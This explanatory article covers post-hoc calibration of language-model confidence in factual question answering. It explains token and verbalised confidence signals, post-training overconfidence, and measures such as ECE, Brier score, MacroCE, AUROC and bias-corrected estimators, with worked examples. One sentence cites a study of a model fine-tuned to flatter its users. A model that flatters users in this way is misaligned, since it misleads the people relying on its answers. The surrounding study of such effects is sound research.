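# Post-hoc calibration of language model confidence in factual question answering

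## What answer confidence is and why it needs calibrating

A language model is a program that continues text. When it answers a factual question, it computes how probable each piece of the answer is as a continuation of the preceding text. Researchers call it a hallucination when the model presents a false answer as fact. Many hallucinations have high probability and read as fluently as correct answers, so readers can't identify them from the raw probabilities or the prose.

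Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer and read as the probability that the answer is correct. A post-hoc calibrator is a small component that turns the language model's signals into such a number. Engineers fit it after training the model, using answers marked right or wrong, without changing the model's weights.

### From a question to a probability

Take the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" The model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each layer of the network then computes a vector of activations at every token position. This vector is the hidden state. The output layer takes the last layer's hidden state at the final position and computes from it one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up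 to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, but suppose this one had only three, "George", "Mary" and "Charlotte", with logits of 3.0, 2.3 and 1.2. The exponentials are about 20.1, 10.0 and 3.3, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model picks "George", adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. If "El" then gets 0.90 and "iot" gets 0.99, the answer is George Eliot, which is correct.

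Three token probabilities now have to become one number. The obvious thing is to multiply them: 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.99 is about 0.53, the probability of exactly this string. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, scored answers by this product and then divided by the total over a list of candidate answers. Where no such list exists, the product punishes length. A three-token answer with 0.9 at every step gets 0.73, and a twenty-token answer with 0.9 at every step gets 0.12, although the model was equally sure all the way through. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, therefore take the geometric mean, which for an answer of L tokens is the L-th root of the product:

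$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\Bigr)^{1/L}$$

This is the sequence confidence. For "George Eliot" it is the cube root of 0.535, or 0.81, and for both of the 0.9 answers it is 0.9. Some researchers, including Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *BaseCal*, prefer the ordinary average, which would be 0.83 for "George Eliot".

Averaging can also hide the model's uncertainty about the fact itself. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token sentence about Eliot's life have probability 0.99 and the one token that determines the fact has 0.20, the sequence confidence is still 0.91.

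The deeper problem is that softmax gives the probability of a particular wording rather than of the answer it expresses. In the example, "Mary" received 0.30, and Eliot's real name was Mary Ann Evans, so much of the probability that "George" missed went to another correct answer. Jiang and colleagues give a real case in which a short passage describes someone who practised for a driving test for months, and the question is how to describe him. The model gave the correct answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04, and gave "dedicated", which means the same thing, 0.94. They paraphrased each candidate by machine-translating it into another language and back, then added up the probabilities. This helps somewhat, though no list of paraphrases is complete. The probability can also be too high, as with a popular misconception, which is a very probable string because so many people have written it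 down.

### Signals that need only text

Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token probabilities, but users can still estimate its confidence from its text output in two ways. Verbalised confidence is the number the model outputs when prompted to give its confidence along with the answer. Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples, drawn with some randomness, that give the same answer.

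*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two confidence signals, the number a model states and its answer's agreement with three further samples. The test used 99 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The paper measured how well each signal ranks right answers above wrong ones by AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The stated number scored 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement scored 0.765 and 0.790.

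Part of the reason is that three samples allow only four different scores. The more important reason is that the extra samples can repeat the original mistake, as all three did for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Resampling varies the wording but does not expose an error that the model makes consistently. Each model made too few errors for the exact sizes of these differences to be reliable.

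Verbalised confidence is fragile in a different way, because it depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues held the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, between 4% and 9% of the scores crossed a threshold of 0.8. There is also evidence that a model's hidden states contain better information about accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), hidden states contain a direction that tracks accuracy well, but it is almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence (the cosine between them is below 0.04). Probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, are meant to read that information directly.

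### Calibration and discrimination

Two different virtues have been running together so far. A confidence is calibrated if it agrees with frequency: of the answers that get 0.7, about 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

Discrimination is about order alone. It is high when correct answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the scale.

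A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 trivia questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its confidence can't help a person decide which answers to check, because every answer has the same score. Suppose a second model gives 0.99 to each of its 50 right answers and 0.95 to each of its 50 wrong ones. A threshold of 0.97 separates the two groups perfectly, but a person who read the scores as probabilities would expect about 3 errors instead of 50.

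Actual models show milder versions of this. Meyer and colleagues also showed each model its answer in a second query and had it report the probability that the answer was true, a signal known as P(True). DeepSeek's scores were much too low, averaging 0.776 although 90.9% of its answers were right, but they still ranked the answers well (AUROC 0.920). For Sonnet, P(True) ranked answers slightly better than the confidence stated with the answer (AUROC 0.959 against 0.937) but was slightly worse calibrated. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.075 against 0.048.

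A fitted curve can correct the second model's confidence scores with very little data. Rescaling can't help the first model because all hundred of its answers have the same score, so improving its confidence estimates requires another signal.

### Overconfidence after post-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in that text. Pre-training therefore produces some calibration as a side effect. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions and to give responses that people prefer. Those aims do not require the probabilities to stay calibrated, and calibration often gets worse.

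Tan and colleagues scored answers from three post-trained models twice, first with each model's own token probabilities and then with those of the base model its developers had started from. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the gaps were larger on Natural Questions. The figures are expected calibration error (ECE), so lower is better.

| Model | TriviaQA, own probabilities | TriviaQA, base model's | Natural Questions, own probabilities | Natural Questions, base model's |
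|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The base model is better calibrated in every case. Two of the three base models are close to calibrated on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions they are still off by roughly a quarter or more, so the common claim that base models are well calibrated depends on the question set. OLMo's developers published checkpoints from several stages of post-training, and Tan and colleagues found that each method made calibration worse. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, was worse calibrated than the original. The cause is less settled. Tan and colleagues collect explanations from other work, including a bias in the reward, a collapse of the distribution onto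 preferred answers, and forgetting of what the model learned in pre-training.

These are small open models. For the commercial models of 2026, the evidence comes mostly from stated confidence. In Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, each model answers 2,500 expert-level questions and states its confidence in each answer. The calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the results of 18 February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 in its thinking mode answered 34.44% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 46. Scale Labs describes the general pattern as systematic overconfidence. On its later leaderboard, the lowest calibration error is 20, for a model that answers 46.50% of the questions correctly, while the most accurate model, at 54.80%, has an error of 39.

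This is a hard test of calibration, perhaps an unfair one, because it includes only questions that the frontier models of the time failed, and many of them require mathematics more than recall. Results on an easier task are more mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values off images of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 out of 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 84.3%.

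Recent figures for pure recall, the case that matters most here, tend to count refusals instead of stated probabilities. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on an internal set of difficult factual questions, without web search. The model was correct on 60.1%, unsure on 12.9% and wrong on 27.0%, so when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the same kind of ratio, wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, and its best value is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The two figures do not rank the models because the questions differ, but the 4% suggests that developers can get a model to hold back. A refusal rate does not show whether such a model's confidence is calibrated on the answers it still gives.

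Models are not always overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them about things no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types, although the same model was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps with different settings. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness) of 0.367, which is worse than the 0.1875 it would have scored by guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence every time.

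It seems best to treat calibration as a property of a model together with a set of questions and a way of asking them, so one measurement of a model's overconfidence is not enough to correct it in every setting.

### The post-hoc recipe

Post-hoc calibration measures how often the model is right at each level of its raw confidence signal, then corrects the signal to match. An engineer first freezes the model, and in practice should also fix the prompt and sampling settings, because a change of phrasing easily moves the scores. The engineer then runs the model on questions with known answers, stores each answer with the available signals (token probabilities, hidden states, repeated samples, or a confidence level the model states), and marks the answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. These marked answers form the calibration set.

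Next comes the fitting. The simplest calibrator is a lookup table. Suppose 400 answers in the calibration set have a sequence confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, and 260 of them are correct. The table then replaces any confidence in that range with 0.65. A smoother choice is Platt scaling, which passes the raw score s through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, a and b:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

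The usual way to fit a and b is to minimise the negative log likelihood, a loss that charges heavily for confident mistakes.

The last step is to test the calibrator on questions that were not used to fit it, because a sufficiently flexible calibrator can memorise its examples. Jiang and colleagues used a stricter test, fitting their calibrators on some datasets and testing them on others.

Post-hoc calibration began with other kinds of model. John Platt proposed his curve in 1999 for support vector machines, a kind of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that a single fitted number, the temperature, could do much the same for neural network classifiers, and their paper made ECE the usual measure of calibration. Jiang and colleagues then applied ECE and these methods to models that answer questions by generating text. They found T5, BART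 and GPT-2 poorly calibrated and improved their calibration with temperature scaling and decision trees. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the model's own judgement, measured by P(True) and by P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer at all.

Post-hoc calibration cannot correct a wrong answer. If a model attributes *Middlemarch* to Charlotte Brontë with a confidence of 0.92 and the calibrator lowers this to 0.25, the answer is still Charlotte Brontë. But with the lower confidence, a user or a program can decide to withhold the answer, look it up, or pass it to a person. Liu and colleagues give this filtering of hallucinated facts as one of the main reasons to calibrate a model.

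Filtering also withholds some correct answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a threshold of 0.6 withholds 25 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. Of the 65 answers that remain, 60 are correct, so accuracy rises from 70% to 92%. If the confidence scores had no discrimination, withholding 35 answers would be equivalent to choosing them at random, and accuracy would stay at 70% on average.

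## Calibration error and accuracy at coverage, worked on ten answers

No single measure covers both calibration and discrimination, so researchers use several. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that each measure needs only a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for every answer. Ten answers are therefore enough to work through all of the measures by hand.

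Suppose a model answers ten questions. The table lists its answers from most to least confident, and the last column gives the accuracy of all answers from the top of the table through each row.

| Rank | Confidence | Mark | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.92 | right | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | wrong | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.85 | right | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | right | 0.80 |
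| 6 | 0.72 | wrong | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.55 | right | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.45 | wrong | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.35 | wrong | 0.50 |

Half the answers are right and the average confidence is 0.707, so the model is overconfident by 0.207 overall. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report this signed difference as the calibration gap. It is a useful first measure, but it can be zero for a badly calibrated model if overconfidence on some answers offsets underconfidence on others.

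### Expected calibration error

ECE is a comparison of confidence with accuracy level by level, which prevents much of that offsetting. A single answer is either right or wrong, so an accuracy exists only for a group of answers. The calculation therefore starts by sorting the answers into M bins of similar confidence. For n answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

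where B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. Liu and colleagues use ten bins of width 0.1. On the ten answers, with each bin including its lower edge, those bins give:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2 right | 0.935 | 1.0 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
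| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1 right, 1 wrong | 0.865 | 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.073 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1 right, 1 wrong | 0.735 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 wrong | 0.650 | 0.0 | 0.650 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 right | 0.550 | 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 wrong | 0.450 | 0.0 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 wrong | 0.350 | 0.0 | 0.350 | 0.035 |

The three lowest bins are empty and add nothing. The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.323.

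A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfident bins fall below it. Here five bins fall below the diagonal and contribute 0.265 to the ECE, while the bins at 0.9 and 0.5 lie above it and contribute 0.058. The difference is the overall gap of 0.207.

### Accuracy at coverage and AUROC

Suppose the model's operator shows only the most confident answers. Acc@q is the accuracy among the q percent of answers with the highest confidence. Four of the top five are right, so acc@50 is 0.80.

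Cov@p starts from a target accuracy instead. It is the largest share of answers, taken from the most confident down, whose accuracy is at least p percent. The top five answers are exactly 80% accurate, and no larger group reaches 80%, so cov@80 is 50%. But Liu and colleagues define the measure with an accuracy "surpassing" p. Only the top one or two answers exceed 80%, so cov@80 is 20% under their definition.

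On a test set of thousands of answers an exact tie hardly matters, but cov@p can still jump, because it depends on the last place in the list where accuracy still meets the target. In the table, accuracy falls from 1.00 to 0.67, climbs back to 0.80 and falls again. A target of 62% gives a coverage of 80%, and a target of 63% gives 60%. Changing the mark on one answer can have a larger effect. If the top answer were wrong, no stretch from the top would reach 80% accuracy, and cov@80 would fall from 50% to 0%, while acc@50 would fall only from 0.80 to 0.60.

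The same thing seems to have happened in Liu and colleagues' test of Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions. They ranked answers by the model's own sequence confidence and by P(IK), which a small trained layer predicts from the question. Acc@50 was almost identical, at 0.288 and 0.286, but Cov@50 was 11.5% for sequence confidence and zero for P(IK). A few errors at the top of a ranking can produce a zero like this. The accuracy target p also has to suit the task, since any ranking gets 100% coverage when p is below the model's overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues set p separately for each task, from 30 to 90.

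AUROC does not require a cut-off. It is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half a pair. Here, five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.92 rank above all five wrong ones, those at 0.85 and 0.75 rank above four each, and the one at 0.55 ranks above two. The total is 20 of 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.80.

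AUROC weights every pair equally, including pairs far down the list that a strict filter would withhold anyway. Suppose a second model's answers, ranked from most to least confident, were one wrong, then five right, then four wrong. AUROC and acc@50 would both still be 0.80. But the second model would be clearly worse for a strict filter, because its most confident answer would be wrong and its cov@90 would be zero instead of 20%.

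Acc@q and cov@p depend on how many of the model's answers are correct, so a stronger model scores higher even if its confidences are random. They are a fair test of calibrators only when every calibrator works on the same answers.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score does without bins. With c for the confidence and y for the mark (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the formula is:

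$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The ten squared differences add up to 2.337, so the score, which is their mean, is 0.234. More than half of the sum comes from the two wrong answers with confidences of 0.88 and 0.72, whose squared differences are 0.774 and 0.518.

Squaring has a purpose beyond making large errors count more. Suppose an answer is right with true probability p and the model gives it confidence c. The expected squared difference is

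$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.7, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.30 at 1. A scoring rule is proper if no other confidence has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other confidence has a worse one. The Brier score and the negative log likelihood, the usual loss for fitting a calibrator, are both strictly proper.

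The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which is linear in c, so the best confidence to report is always at one end of the scale. With the same true probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives a better (lower) score of 0.30.

### MacroCE

A measure for question answering uses absolute differences anyway, and on purpose. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, wanted a score that shows whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They preferred absolute differences because squaring favours middling confidences, which help a user less in deciding whether to trust an answer. They also worried that in an accurate model the few wrong answers would hardly affect an average over everything. So their macro-average calibration error, MacroCE, averages the two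 kinds of answer separately and then takes the mean:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{\text{right}}(1-c_i) + \frac{1}{n_W}\sum_{\text{wrong}} c_i\right)$$

Here n_R and n_W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Confidence is on average 0.196 below 1 for the right answers and 0.610 above 0 for the wrong ones, so MacroCE, the mean of these two gaps, is 0.403.

MacroCE simplifies to 0.5 minus half the difference between the mean confidence of right answers (0.804 here) and that of wrong answers (0.610), so the proportion of right answers has no effect on it. Consistent with this, when Si and colleagues resampled their data to accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, the uncalibrated ECE changed greatly while MacroCE stayed nearly the same.

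It also follows that MacroCE doesn't measure calibration as this subject defines it. Subtracting 0.1 from every confidence would not change MacroCE, and any constant confidence gets 0.5, even a perfectly calibrated one. Because the measure isn't proper, exaggerating confidences can improve it. Raising every confidence of 0.7 or more to 1 and lowering the others to 0 improves MacroCE from 0.403 to 0.300, but it worsens the Brier score from 0.234 to 0.300 and gives two false answers a confidence of 1. Si and colleagues accept that MacroCE is unsuitable for uses where an honest confidence would be middling.

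### When every answer gets the same confidence

If all ten answers are instead given a confidence of 0.5, they fall into one bin whose mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, and ECE drops from 0.323 to zero. Like the constant 0.7 in the earlier trivia example, this confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing among the answers.

The table compares this with a gentler change that squares every original confidence, so 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.35 becomes 0.12. For the constant, acc@50 is the average accuracy over random choices of five answers, and cov@80 includes or excludes all tied answers together.

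| Measure | Original | Squared | All 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0.323 | 0.227 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.234 | 0.189 | 0.250 |
| MacroCE | 0.403 | 0.370 | 0.500 |
| acc@50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| cov@80 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The constant has a better ECE but does worse on every other measure. Si and colleagues produced the same result with real data. Their system finds Wikipedia passages and extracts an answer from them. On Natural Questions, its raw ECE was 30.4 percentage points. They then gave every test answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on a separate development set. This lowered ECE to 2.0, compared with 4.7 for temperature scaling, which hardly changed MacroCE. The constant's MacroCE was 50.0, as the formula requires. Confidences can also become nearly constant unintentionally. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token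 Confidence Fails* (2026) warns that ECE stays deceptively low if the confidences collapse into a narrow range around the average accuracy, so it pairs every ECE with a calibration plot.

Lowering ECE this way doesn't require knowing the accuracy. Giving each of the ten answers the model's average confidence, 0.707, reduces ECE to 0.207, because gaps in opposite directions offset each other when bins merge. Merging can therefore lower ECE but never raise it. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves more generally that replacing all predictions with their average never increases the error under any calibration measure known at the time, whatever the outcomes.

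They also give a more troubling example. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and a model outputs each of them exactly. No two predictions coincide, so if ECE groups only identical predictions, each answer forms its own group with an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least one third. A model that always outputs 0.5 is a worse forecaster but looks much better calibrated, because its ECE shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

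Hartline and colleagues propose a replacement that removes the advantage of misreporting. It splits the confidence scale in two, squares the sum of the errors c − y on each side, adds the squares, divides by n² and averages the result over all possible split points. A model that reports the true probabilities gets the lowest expected value. The ten answers get 0.034 on this measure. The constant 0.5 again gets zero, as it should, because it is calibrated. A better calibration measure can stop penalising a model for reporting its true probabilities in detail, but it still can't show whether a confidence is useful for ranking. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) adds that such a measure for yes-or-no outcomes loses its guarantee when applied directly to a model's confidence in its top answer, and derives a correction.

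The squared column shows the reverse case. Squaring is strictly increasing on this scale, so it preserves the ranking of the answers by confidence. The top q percent contains the same answers as before, as does every top-ranked set that cov@p considers, and every pair in the AUROC count keeps its order. The same is true for any strictly increasing function, including Platt scaling with a positive slope. Such a calibrator can reduce calibration error, but it can't improve accuracy for an operator who shows a fixed share of the answers.

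A lookup table fails the condition because it gives every answer in a bin the same value, which creates ties and discards the order within the bin. The function must also act on the final confidence. Correcting the logits of each token changes the token probabilities before they are averaged, which can change the order of two answers.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score rises only from 0.234 to 0.250 when the constant replaces the original confidences, although all the information about order is gone. The reason is that the score combines three quantities. With the same bins as before, and ā for the overall accuracy,

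$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\bar a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

The calibration term is a squared version of ECE. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each bin is from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. The base-rate term depends only on how often the model is right. For the ten answers, calibration minus resolution plus the base-rate term is 0.134 − 0.150 + 0.250 = 0.234. The formula is exact if all answers in a bin share one confidence, and here the differences within bins affect only the fourth decimal place. The constant removes both the calibration and resolution terms, which are nearly equal, so the total rises only from 0.234 to 0.250.

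The base-rate term makes comparisons between models unreliable. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, far better than the score for the ten answers, even though its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The term is also small for a model that is nearly always wrong. In Liu and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned with label smoothing had the lowest Brier score of all methods, 0.175, but also the lowest acc@50, 0.181. The model was probably wrong so often that low confidence alone produced a good score. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a similar conflict between ECE and the Brier score in a language where a model's accuracy had collapsed, and advises against interpreting either one when accuracy is at or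 below chance.

A partial remedy is to divide the Brier score by the score of the best constant confidence, which is the base-rate term. The Brier skill score is 1 minus that ratio, and it is a fairer summary than the Brier score alone. For the ten answers it is 1 − 0.234/0.250, or about 0.065, so these confidences score only 6.5% better than the constant.

### Why ECE depends on the bins

The ECE of 0.323 was calculated with ten bins. For the same answers, the ECE is 0.207 with one, two or five bins of equal width, 0.373 with twenty bins, and 0.403 with a separate bin for each answer.

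Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose half the answers between 0.6 and 0.7 have a confidence of 0.61 and are right 40% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.69 and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the bin's gap is zero, although every confidence in it is off by 0.21. Narrow bins can exaggerate miscalibration, because they hold so few answers that their accuracy is mostly luck.

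ECE also depends on the type of bin. Equal-mass bins contain equal numbers of answers, whereas equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence. Dividing the ten answers into five equal-mass bins of two gives an ECE of 0.233. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) says equal-mass bins are often preferable because modern models' confidences cluster near the top of the scale, so a few equal-width bins carry nearly all the weight. Equal-mass bins also have a lower bias. A method called ECEsweep chooses the number of equal-mass bins from the data, adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its measurements of language models. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) tries the usual ten and fifteen bins as well as a simpler rule that sets the number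 to the cube root of the sample size, which gives ten bins for 1,000 answers and four for 100.

The effect of bin choice on ECE varies in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and found that ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The model stated almost all its confidences as 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers at once. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, by contrast, one model's ECE in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 to 25 bins. Si and colleagues also found little difference between equal-width and equal-mass bins. Bin choice seems to be a concern mainly when stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. For that case, ffrench-Constant and colleagues add a smoothed version of ECE that has no bin edges.

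### Why small samples inflate ECE

ECE has a bias that no choice of bin edges removes. The answer with confidence 0.65 is alone in its bin. If its true probability of being right is exactly 0.65, it is right 65% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.35, and wrong 35% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.65. The average gap is 0.455 even though the calibration is perfect, because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

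Repeating this calculation for all seven occupied bins gives an average ECE of 0.310 for a perfectly calibrated model with these ten confidences. The observed ECE of 0.323 is only slightly higher, so despite being large, it is almost no evidence of miscalibration.

Real test sets are larger, but the bias is still visible at a few hundred answers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated subsets of different sizes from 771 questions that one DeepSeek model had answered. The mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 questions, 0.252 with 100 and 0.240 with 500. Its standard deviation fell from 0.038 with 50 questions to 0.008 with 500, but the second figure is somewhat too low because subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily.

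*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses the calculation as a routine check. It simulates answers by marking each one right with a probability equal to its confidence, then computes their ECE. It repeats this 300 times and takes the 95th percentile of the simulated ECEs as the chance floor. In its example, two of the four groups of decisions had an ECE below their floor, so only the other two gave reason to call the model over- or underconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) requires a similar comparison when a researcher splits results into groups, because ECE is more biased in small groups and picking out the worst group exaggerates it further.

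A floor doesn't show which of two calibrators is better, so researchers usually resample the test questions with replacement many times and see how much the result varies, a method called the bootstrap. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a base model had an ECE of 0.097 on 1,000 MMLU questions, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 0.126. A version trained to flatter its users had an ECE 0.006 higher, a difference far too small to be evidence of a real change at that sample size. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) compared two ways of computing confidence on 15 combinations of model and test. The difference in ECE was statistically clear on 11 of them, and the other four all used the same set of 466 questions. An improvement of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE on a few hundred questions is weak evidence unless it is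 reported with an interval.

### Better estimates of calibration error

One way to correct the estimate is to subtract its bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives corrections of this kind for the squared and absolute versions of ECE. It recommends them for formal tests, because tests that use the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

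*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no estimator of ECE, corrected or not, is accurate for every possible pattern of miscalibration, however large the sample. For confidences around 0.5, there is always some pattern for which the average estimate of squared ECE is off by at least 0.125. This is because accuracy could rise and fall between neighbouring confidences too rapidly for any sample to show. Models rarely show such patterns, and much better estimates are possible if accuracy changes gradually with confidence.

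Their own proposal, rankECE, needs no bins. Sort the answers by confidence, take each error y − c, multiply it by the error of the next answer in the list, add the products and divide by n:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - c_i)(y_{i+1} - c_{i+1})$$

Neighbours in the list have almost the same confidence. If the model is calibrated, their errors are independent and the products of neighbouring errors average zero. If it is overconfident in that region, both errors tend to be negative, which makes their product positive. The expected value of the measure never exceeds the true squared ECE, so on average it doesn't overstate miscalibration. For the ten answers it is −0.021, which is negative because of sampling noise. Like the simulated average of 0.310, this result indicates that ten answers are too few to show that the model is miscalibrated.

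*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead treats calibration error as the amount by which the best possible recalibration would improve a proper score. For the ten answers, the best correction that never reverses their order gives 1 to the top two, 2/3 to the next three, 1/3 to the three after those and 0 to the last two. It lowers the Brier score from 0.234 to 0.133, so the calibration error on the squared scale is about 0.10. This estimate is too high because the correction was fitted and scored on the same answers. V-ECE fits the correction on part of the data and measures the improvement on the rest. An imperfect correction can only make the measured improvement smaller, so on average the estimate can be too low but not too high. With a different loss, the method also works for the absolute gaps of ordinary ECE.

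Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 real two-class classifiers, drawing new labels from known probabilities so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the draws, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE, and estimators that fit and measure on the same data were better at ranking the eight classifiers of each dataset. The classifiers were for tabular data and mostly well calibrated already (the median true error was 0.012), so the figures may not carry over to language models. They do suggest that equal-mass ECE is a reasonable default for comparing calibrators on the same test set, though the value it gives is probably too high.

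### Choosing a measure for the use

Confidence that people will read as a probability needs to be calibrated. ECE with equal-mass bins, a chance floor and an interval is a sensible main measure, and the signed gap shows whether confidence is too high or too low. The Brier score on the same answers helps catch a calibrator that gives every answer the same confidence. If ECE falls while the Brier score rises, the calibrator has probably discarded information about which answers are right.

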